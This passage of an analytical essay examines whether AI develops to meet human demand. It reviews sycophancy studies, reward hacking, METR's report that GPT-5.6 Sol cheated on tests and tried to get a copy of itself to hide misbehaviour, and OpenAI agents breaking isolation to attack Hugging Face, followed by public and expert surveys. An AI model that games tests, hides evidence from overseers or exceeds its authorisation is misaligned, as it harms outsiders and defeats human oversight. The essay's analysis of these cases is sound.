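*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

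Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to an AI model that supported them or one that didn't, and each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with it for eight rounds.

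After the live chat, people who had talked to the supportive model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point lower. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its influence on their judgement.

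People nonetheless liked the supportive model better. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

However, these results do not isolate the effect of flattery. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite. The difference between the groups could therefore come from support, criticism, or both. The conflicts in the live chat were also deliberately ambiguous, so some people who became more certain they were right may have been right.

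Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. They removed validating language from the neutral model's answers but did not tell it to disagree. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral model did. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that some of the effect they found came from criticism making people reconsider.

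Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI model discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. At the end, people with a sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic model would be less satisfied about 56 percent of the time. People with the sycophantic model spent just as much time with others and showed no loss of intellectual humility, but they had become nearly as willing to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

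In a separate test, 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. These people said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

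A model can also mislead people without flattering them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became slightly more confident, by about 5 points over three rounds. The paper argues that when an AI keeps supplying examples that fit a user's guess, even a perfectly rational person can become too sure of the guess, because they never see the examples that would refute it.

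More flattery wins more approval only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same OpenAI model four sets of instructions. They measured each version's accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The table gives the ratings relative to the version that put accuracy first.

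| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | Baseline | Baseline |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accurate version least, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model. Developers would therefore lose approval by making their models more candid in this way, and gain little or none by making them more flattering. The April update fits this pattern, since people soon disliked its extra flattery.

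Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the accurate version contradicted them. The difference matters because workers say they prefer straightforward systems to polite ones. They may mean it, but want a straightforward system that isn't cold. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or, in a second study, in the quality of the emails people wrote with them. But the emails were easy to write, and someone deciding whether to leave a job has more to lose from bad advice.

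People tend to prefer agreement, by modest margins. There is good evidence that agreement leaves them surer of themselves than criticism would, but the evidence that it leaves them worse off than a neutral answer would is much weaker. None of these studies lasted longer than three weeks.

### When users wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users protested. Some found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. The restored version predated the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, but it was still rather warm. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

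This is unusually direct evidence for the demand claim. OpenAI had decided what its customers should use, and it reversed the decision when they objected. It responded only to effective demand, meaning demand backed by money, since people with free accounts did not get the model back. The protesters had influence only while there were enough of them to matter to OpenAI, and the few who remained in February lost the model.

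It is harder to say whether GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it. The sycophancy experiments suggest caution about a model that people value for making them feel understood. But treating every attachment to a chatbot as a symptom of a problem would repeat an error economists warn about, which is assuming that outsiders know better than people themselves what is good for them. Some users may have been lonelier without it, and others may just have built their work habits around it.

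### Rewarded for passing the test

Developers can avoid some of the problems with human approval by rewarding a model only when it completes a task that software can check. This creates a different problem, called reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a developer might ask a model to write a program that calculates shipping costs, and reward it if the program gives the right answer for five sample parcels. The model could write a program that recognises those five parcels and returns the expected numbers, which would get full marks but be useless for any other parcel.

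Such tricks can spread quickly during training even if they start rare. Suppose a model uses a trick in 2 percent of its attempts and earns a reward nine times in ten when it does, while its honest attempts earn one three times in ten. In a simplified form of training, each approach becomes more common in proportion to how often it earns a reward. The odds that the model uses a trick then triple every round, and after four rounds it uses a trick in 62 percent of its attempts.

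The developer can reverse this by catching tricks and giving them no reward, but must catch more than two-thirds of them before tricks are rewarded less often than honest work. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 5 percent of the time, the developer must catch more than 94 percent. Cheating therefore has the greatest advantage over honest work on tasks the model cannot yet do, which are often the ones developers most want it to learn.

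METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

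The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is METR's usual method and seems the fairest to a customer, who gets nothing from a faked result. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

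OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its own safety document for the model, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* on the day of the model's limited release. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. If so, some cheating results from vague rules, and developers could reduce it by stating the rules more clearly, although human employees don't usually need to be told not to forge results.

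### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the computer-security skills of its AI agents, a large group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks.

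Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face was not the customer and, like the office manager's customers, had no say in how the agents worked. Unlike the manager, OpenAI did not gain from the failure, and it was soon named in the news.

In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation. Many customers would presumably have paid for a more capable agent, so the decision cost OpenAI sales, at least for a while. The company may have been acting for its customers as well as the public, because a business that gives an agent access to its accounts needs to know that the agent will do only what it is authorised to do.

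### Who wants the fault fixed

One can read all these cases as ordinary engineering faults. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after four days and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release. Customers do not want programs that only appear to work, so a developer that reduces cheating has a better product to sell. On this reading, AI still develops towards what people ask for, with mistakes along the way, as aircraft and medicines did.

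The other reading is that a request does not determine what a system learns to do. Training rewards whatever scores well, and the score only approximates what the user or developer wanted. Developers fix the faults that people notice, but the remaining faults become harder to find as models take on longer tasks and people check a smaller share of their work.

Both readings have some truth, and which one matters more depends on who notices the fault and who suffers from it. A shop that receives a useless shipping program will complain as soon as the program gets the price of a parcel wrong, so demand works fairly well against cheating that harms the buyer. It works less well against sycophancy, because many users like it and may never see a franker answer. It protects outsiders such as Hugging Face least, since they have to rely on the developer's conscience, publicity or the law.

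Shapira and colleagues draw a related distinction between rewards based on a check meant to measure correctness and rewards based on people's preferences. If a model passes the check with a wrong answer, the check is badly specified, and developers can try to write a better one. But a reward based on preferences may accurately reflect what people like. In that case, sycophancy is less a software defect than a result of training the model to please people, and better engineering will not remove it unless developers choose a different goal.

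### Why this does not show aims of its own

The evidence that sycophancy is a lasting aim is weak. When Naveed and Fain changed only the instructions, the same model went from keeping the right answer 82 percent of the time to 9 percent. A system that wanted to please people for its own sake should have resisted instructions to put accuracy first. GPT-4o's behaviour in April looks more like a habit that training had strengthened and that OpenAI could replace by restoring an older version.

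Reward hacking looks more like a purpose, because an agent may try one route after another until it gets the score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far out of their way to learn how the evaluation worked. But learning this could have been an instrumental goal, a means of doing well in the evaluation they had been given. If the agents had a lasting aim, they would pursue it in unrelated jobs or under new instructions. Neither of METR's investigations established that they would, and neither ruled it out. METR's June tests mainly concerned what the model could do, not what it tended to do.

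In the most troubling incidents in METR's June report, which OpenAI had disclosed to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The model may have been trying only to finish a single task without interruption, which is often why people cover up a mistake. But if a model did have a lasting aim, concealment would make that aim harder to find.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring how easy the misbehaviour was to see. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its agents closely and with not training the model on its written reasoning, since that would have encouraged the model to disguise its intentions in that reasoning. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic search for power. METR said it might worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might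 only have learned to avoid detection.

In either case, a customer would see an agent that does its work and breaks no rules. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't tell the two cases apart, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

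## How the public expects AI to evolve

Most people cannot inspect how a company trains or tests its AI, so they form their expectations from the chatbots they use, the news they follow and the films they have seen. None of the surveys below asked people directly whether AI will develop to meet human needs. The closest questions were whether AI will do good, whether people will keep control of it, whether machines will think or act on their own, and when advanced AI will arrive.

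These answers are weak evidence of what AI will do, because a majority can be wrong about the future. They are better evidence of whether people feel that AI has served them so far. They also matter because expectations affect how people vote and what they buy.

### The public and the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of public and expert views. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Most of the questions were about the next 20 years.

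| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States | 35% | 15% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will harm me personally | 43% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI is very likely to make people happier | 6% | 22% |
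| AI is very likely to cause major harm to people | 35% | 20% |
| I want more control over AI's role in my life | 55% | 57% |

The two groups could both be right about how AI will affect them personally, since an AI researcher whose salary is rising can expect to gain while a translator expects to lose. Their expectations for the country as a whole are harder to reconcile.

The experts were less optimistic about some outcomes. Sixty-two percent expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. Seventy-four percent thought higher productivity very likely, but only 22 percent said the same of greater happiness, so at least 52 percent thought the first very likely but not the second. Many of the people who build and study AI therefore doubt one version of the benefit claim, even though they expect AI to do what people ask of it.

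The experts and the public nearly agreed in wanting more control over AI. People who felt that their purchases already steered AI would have little reason to want more control, so this result counts slightly against the claim that demand steers AI. But the question also covers AI that other people choose, such as an employer's software for sorting job applications.

According to Pew Research Center, 40 percent of the public thought AI would probably think on its own within 20 years, while 48 percent of experts considered this unlikely. "Think on its own" is as ambiguous as "autonomy", so the two groups may have understood it differently.

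The experts Pew Research Center surveyed lived in the United States, worked on AI in some way and had recently spoken or published at one of 21 AI conferences. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading research meeting, to trade events such as The AI Summit New York. Pew emailed 7,933 people, and about one in eight completed the survey. Pew did not weight their answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession well enough to correct for who failed to reply.

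The experts were probably more optimistic partly because most of them were men. Sixty-three percent of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of female experts. Given the overall figure of 56 percent, about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent, still nearly three times the public's 17 percent. Where the experts worked made less difference, since 63 percent of those in business and 55 percent of those at universities were positive.

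### More use, no more enthusiasm

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. The 2023 survey was the first after ChatGPT came out, and the share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The margin of error in June 2026 was 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small changes since 2023 may not reflect real changes in opinion.

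The overall share of adults who are concerned has held steady, but it has changed within age groups. Between 2024 and 2026, it rose from 39 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 56 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64, though figures for a single age group are less precise. Expectations about work have worsened more clearly. In 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent.

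People became gloomier about AI even as more of them used it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, when Pew asked the question slightly differently. It also found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent too slowly.

That 2 percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that the general public's wishes determine how fast AI develops. Krier's version of the demand claim fits the figure better because he meant paying customers, and a few hundred large companies can want faster progress even if hardly any voters do. People may also like what a product does for them while wishing the industry behind it would slow down.

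Gottfried and colleagues also asked how chatbots had affected people so far. Thirty percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. For happiness, the figures were 8 and 5 percent. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users felt more productive and one in six felt happier. In 2024, the experts had forecast much the same pattern for the next 20 years.

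### What Americans hope for, and whom they trust

Anthropic paid for a larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic reports that when respondents picked their top three from a list of 17 hopes for AI, 48 percent included curing diseases such as cancer. Helping people with disabilities came next at 36 percent, and 23 percent chose making life easier in general.

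Few of the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed that winter put progress for society first. But the interviewer had asked what AI would do "for you", whereas the Public Record asked about hopes for AI and offered a list of answers. The same person could want help with email from her own chatbot and a cure for cancer from AI as a whole. She can pay for the chatbot herself, but she has no obvious way to commission the cure.

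Sixty-four percent of respondents were worried about job loss, 56 percent about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52 percent about misinformation. These figures may overstate the public's fear, because Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". More people were worried about misuse by criminals, governments or terrorists than about an AI that "goes rogue".

Most people who fear becoming dependent on AI do not already depend on it. Roughly a fifth of those who worried about dependence said they would suffer significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. That means about 11 percent of Americans were both worried and reliant, and 15 percent were reliant but not worried. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. People who fear dependence may instead avoid using AI much, or they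 may worry that their children will become dependent.

Seventy-five percent of Americans thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own jobs. This suggests that developers can't assume people will welcome any tool that works well enough, although people were generally more willing to accept AI for the tasks they thought it did best.

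Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI develops, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 43 percent for independent experts and 20 percent for the federal government. Seventy-one percent wanted government to take part in developing and regulating AI. The figure was 74 percent among the roughly 6 percent who used AI every day both at work and at home, so even frequent users mostly did not want to leave AI's direction to the market. Many Americans evidently want the government to step in but expect it to do the job badly, since 67 percent in the Pew survey of February 2026 had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively.

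Anthropic, which chose the survey questions, sells AI and has published proposals for regulating it. It therefore has some interest in showing public support for regulation, but none in showing distrust of AI companies. The large sample keeps random error to 0.6 points, but it cannot correct for differences between people who join online survey panels and people who don't.

Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, also ran a national survey asking Americans about AI's effects by 2040. It found that 66 percent expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy, while 55 percent expected this for employment opportunities and 37 percent for wealth inequality. Not all experts share the optimism of those Pew surveyed. When the centre put similar questions to technology experts, who weren't chosen at random, 70 percent expected AI to be bad for inequality.

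### A helper that people can't control

The survey questions closest to whether AI will follow human needs come from a German study. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts short statements about AI in ten years' time. *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

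People used a six-point scale to rate how likely each statement was to come true, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen). The table gives average ratings, so +39 does not mean that 39 percent agreed.

| In ten years | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports me as a helper in my tasks | +39 | +87 |
| AI makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +34 | +57 |
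| An elite influences AI | +28 | +52 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | +18 | −24 |
| AI is always subordinate to us in working life | −5 | −15 |
| AI has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 |
| AI increases the wealth of many people | −18 | +24 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |

The experts were more confident than the public that AI would help them and that it would make independent decisions. Neither group expected it to always remain subordinate at work. The public leaned towards thinking that this independence would lead to people losing control, whereas the experts apparently expected people to be able to take back the decisions they handed over.

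The statement about an elite is the closest item in these surveys to a question about the demand claim. Both the public and the experts thought it would probably come true, the experts more strongly, and both disliked the prospect. The public also expected AI to be a useful helper but didn't expect many people to get richer, which fits the earlier example of the contract checker better than that of the crop helper.

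Each person rated 15 of the study's 71 statements, so about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each one. If ratings of a single statement varied as much as ratings in general did, an expert average could be off by about 26 points and a public average by about 9. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 42-point gap over loss of control, but it could easily explain the gap over subordination.

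The experts were also a convenience sample. Brauner and colleagues started with their own academic networks, wrote to about 450 researchers and asked them to pass the invitation on. Most of the 119 participants worked in Germany, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

The typical participant spent under ten minutes on the whole survey, so the ratings are closer to first reactions than to forecasts. They are also old. In *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, a PsyPost article on the study, Petrova (2026) notes that the data come from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and constantly in the news. Companies had hardly begun to sell AI agents then, and people who have since used one might answer differently, though it isn't obvious how.

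### Can the same person expect both?

On average, the German public thought AI was likely to help them and humans were likely to lose control of it. These averages come mostly from different people, because each of the 1,100 respondents rated 15 randomly drawn statements, and only about 46 would have rated both statements. The published averages therefore can't show whether individuals hold both views.

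Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that about three-quarters of Americans were willing to let AI help with day-to-day tasks. In 2024, 63 percent had said AI would never reach a point where they would trust it with important decisions. The two shares add up to about 138 percent, so at least about 38 percent of Americans must hold both views.

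The table shows the same calculation for other answers. Its last column gives how many people would hold both views if accepting help were unrelated to the other view.

| View | Share who hold it | Would also accept help, at least | If the views are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will never be fit to make important decisions for me | 63% | 38% | 47% |
| I want more control over AI's role in my life | 55% | 30% | 41% |
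| I am more concerned than excited | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| AI will probably think on its own | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| AI will probably cause major harm to people | 35% | 10% | 26% |

The answers come from surveys in 2024 and 2025, so the overlaps are approximate. None of these views is quite the same as expecting to lose control of AI, though the last two come closest. At least one American in ten must both expect major harm from AI and be willing to let it help with everyday tasks.

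People can consistently accept help from AI and still expect it to cause major harm. Using it is a personal decision, but the harm depends on what everyone else does, including armies and employers. Refusing an AI meal plan does nothing to stop a bank from using AI to refuse loans, so a person might as well accept the meal plan. If most people reason this way, demand for AI will keep growing even among those who expect major harm from it, much as Blackmore predicted.

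Some people may also feel they never had a choice about AI. Yam compared AI with the early internet. In 1999, when around 40 percent of Americans were online, 62 percent said in a poll that they liked having access to so much information. She said people decided to go online, whereas they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Wiblin added that someone who dislikes smartphones can do without one, but can't opt out of AI if it takes over their job.

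The comparison with 1999 is only suggestive, because Pew asked about access to information, not whether the internet would be good for society. Yam called it "a bit of an apples and oranges comparison".

### Two years to AGI, five to human-level AI

Americans have also guessed when advanced AI will arrive. The Sentience Institute, which studies the moral status of animals and machines, runs a national survey called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports the 2021 and 2023 results. In 2023, the median guess was two years for AGI and five years for each of superintelligence, human-level AI and AI with feelings.

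These medians leave out everyone who answered that the event would never happen, so they make the public seem to have expected it sooner than it did. If a quarter of people had answered "never", for example, the median for the whole group would have been the date by which two-thirds of the others expected the event.

The three-year gap between the dates people expect for AGI and for human-level AI is stranger, because researchers often use the two terms for roughly the same thing. The gap suggests that many people were reacting to the wording. "Artificial general intelligence" may sound like a better chatbot, and "human-level" like a person. These dates are therefore poor evidence of when people expect any particular ability.

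Many Americans are open to the idea that machines will have minds. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), nearly 40 percent of respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey thought sentient AI was possible, and less than a quarter thought it impossible. Nineteen percent thought some existing AI was already sentient. People also attributed more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and more of them supported bans on sentience-related technology.

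Arikha's argument that machines will evolve to suit us would not reassure these people, because they reject or doubt its premise that machines have no feelings. But their view doesn't refute hers. Chatbots imitate human conversation well, so someone who finds one convincing has learned little about whether it feels anything.

### Films, wording and the person answering

Yam said that when Pew let people describe AI's risks in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She thought films had prepared the public to fear AI long before chatbots existed, whereas she could not remember a film that portrayed smartphones as sinister.

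Films can't fully explain the public's concern, because *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and concern jumped between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT may have made an old story seem relevant. News coverage hasn't been uniformly frightening either. A study that Brauner and colleagues cite found that three decades of *New York Times* articles about AI were more positive than negative.

Many of the fears people described to Pew concern everyday uses of AI. A teacher worried that children who hand difficult work to AI will miss "the struggle of what real learning is". Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), based on the same survey of 5,023 adults, found that 53 percent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively. Among the 25 percent who saw high benefits, Yam said, 41 percent mentioned efficiency, such as saving time. The same feature of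 AI can easily prompt both hope and fear, since a chatbot that finishes a child's homework in a minute saves time but also takes away the child's practice.

Two surveys can't show whether Americans' fears of being personally harmed by AI have eased, because they appear to have offered different answers. In 2024, 43 percent told Pew that AI would harm them personally. In February 2026, 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves, but that survey also let people answer "equally positive and negative", and 27 percent did. The 2024 figures leave no room for such an answer. Many of those 27 percent might have chosen "harm" if they had been given the 2024 options.

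People's expectations also depend on whom the question is about. An earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, described in Communications of the ACM, found that 62 percent expected AI to have a major impact on workers over 20 years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves. In February 2026, people were also gloomier about society than about themselves, with 40 percent expecting AI to affect society negatively. Some people may be too confident that they will be an exception. Others may be retired, or worried about something like elections, where AI could do harm without changing anyone's daily life.

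### Outside the United States

Americans may be unusually worried about AI. In *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. Brauner and colleagues describe a study, published in 2021, of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. People in developed countries mostly expressed worry or futuristic expectations, those in developing countries were more enthusiastic, and South Koreans stressed AI's practical usefulness.

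The hopes of Claude's users also varied with what they lacked. Someone with no accountant, lawyer or nearby doctor has more to gain from a chatbot than someone who has all three, and may have less to lose if it disrupts office work. If that explains the pattern, people in Lagos could accept the benefit claim and people in Ohio could reject it without either group being mistaken. However, the eight-country study predates ChatGPT, and enthusiasm in poorer countries may fade as it did among young Americans. The share of young Americans who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2026.

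Low expectations may also weaken the public's influence over AI. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes research from LMU Munich and the University of Vienna that found most people think AI displaces more work than it creates. The more strongly people believed this, the less satisfied they were with democracy and the less they took part in political debates about future technology. The researchers say the belief causes the withdrawal. If so, the people who most expect AI to leave them worse off are the least likely to press governments to change how AI develops.

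## How experts expect AI to evolve, and how past forecasts fared

Experts have more influence than the public over how AI develops, since many of them build it or advise people who do. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked specialists whether people would still control the decisions that AI helps them make.

### Who will be in control in 2035

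In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, 540 people said whether they expected developers to design AI systems by 2035 so that people could "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" in their lives. Fifty-six percent said no and 44 percent said yes.

Robert Atkinson, one of the optimists, came close to stating the demand claim. Atkinson, who runs a technology policy think tank, argued that a company can't sell a system that doesn't improve people's lives, because nobody will use it. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also expected people to keep control, but because laws would set high standards for human oversight and shut down any system that fell short. If Rotenberg is right, customer demand alone would not have been enough to keep people in control.

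Many of the pessimists also considered who sells the systems and why. Christopher Savage, a lawyer, agreed that AI could in theory help people make rational decisions in their own interest, but he suspected that most of it would come from companies that want to steer those decisions. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people can override a search engine's default settings but hardly ever do.

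Stephen Downes, who works on online learning, posted his answer on his blog as *The Future of Human Agency* (2023). His example is a credit agency that decides whether someone can make a large purchase. The example is a good reply to Atkinson because the borrower, like the office manager's customers, has no say in which software is used.

The yes and no answers are closer than they look. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, whom Pew listed among those saying yes, expected AI brands to compete to suit each customer's values, but he also expected AI to run public policy without people in charge. Downes noted that the question could mean either that controllable technology will exist or that most technology will be controllable, and he was confident only of the first. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the real issue was "which humans are in control". Jones regretted that nobody had asked whether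 all this would be good for people, which is the subject of the benefit claim.

### Why volunteers can't speak for a field

Pew calls this a "nonscientific canvassing". The organisers first wrote to a mostly US-based group of experts they had identified in earlier projects, and counted whoever chose to reply. With a random sample of 540, a result of 56 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so it would indicate a small but real majority. That margin doesn't apply to volunteers. If the field were evenly divided, but people who worried about control were only 27 percent more likely to reply, the result would still be 56 to 44.

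A survey of the audience at a public Harvard event on the risks of AI suggests how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. The wording differed slightly and AI had improved in between, but much of the gap probably arose because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

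Elon University has continued these canvassings without Pew. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), nearly 300 experts answered three multiple-choice questions and nearly 200 wrote essays. Most expected AI to change people's abilities and behaviour in ways at least "deep and meaningful". According to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, many feared that AI would weaken people's sense of purpose and alter how they think and relate to each other, while some hoped for more curiosity and creativity. We can't tell whether experts had become gloomier since 2022, because the earlier canvassing asked about the design of machines and this one asked about changes in people.

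The next canvassing ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The Center Square reported that more than 4,000 experts were invited and 386 answered at least part of it. Of those who answered, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. According to Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026), they worried less about a sudden disaster than about people slowly losing control by relying on AI for decisions. Kulveit and colleagues had described much the same danger.

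### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys, instead of recruiting through a network of contacts. It has run four surveys since 2016 and published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026.

The answers to that survey date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. The survey therefore probably misses many of the people who decide what to build.

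AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance of this happening.

| Survey | Respondents | 50 percent chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
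| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected date came 27 years closer, although only 8 years had passed. Researchers moved it earlier in every survey. Unbiased forecasters should sometimes move a date later, so this pattern suggests that the early surveys underestimated how fast AI would improve. However, the respondents changed between surveys, and none of these dates has arrived yet.

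The wording of the question affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey. AI Impacts asked some participants when every occupation would be fully automatable, and in the 2024 survey their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2098. This conflicts with the forecast for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the same conflict in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

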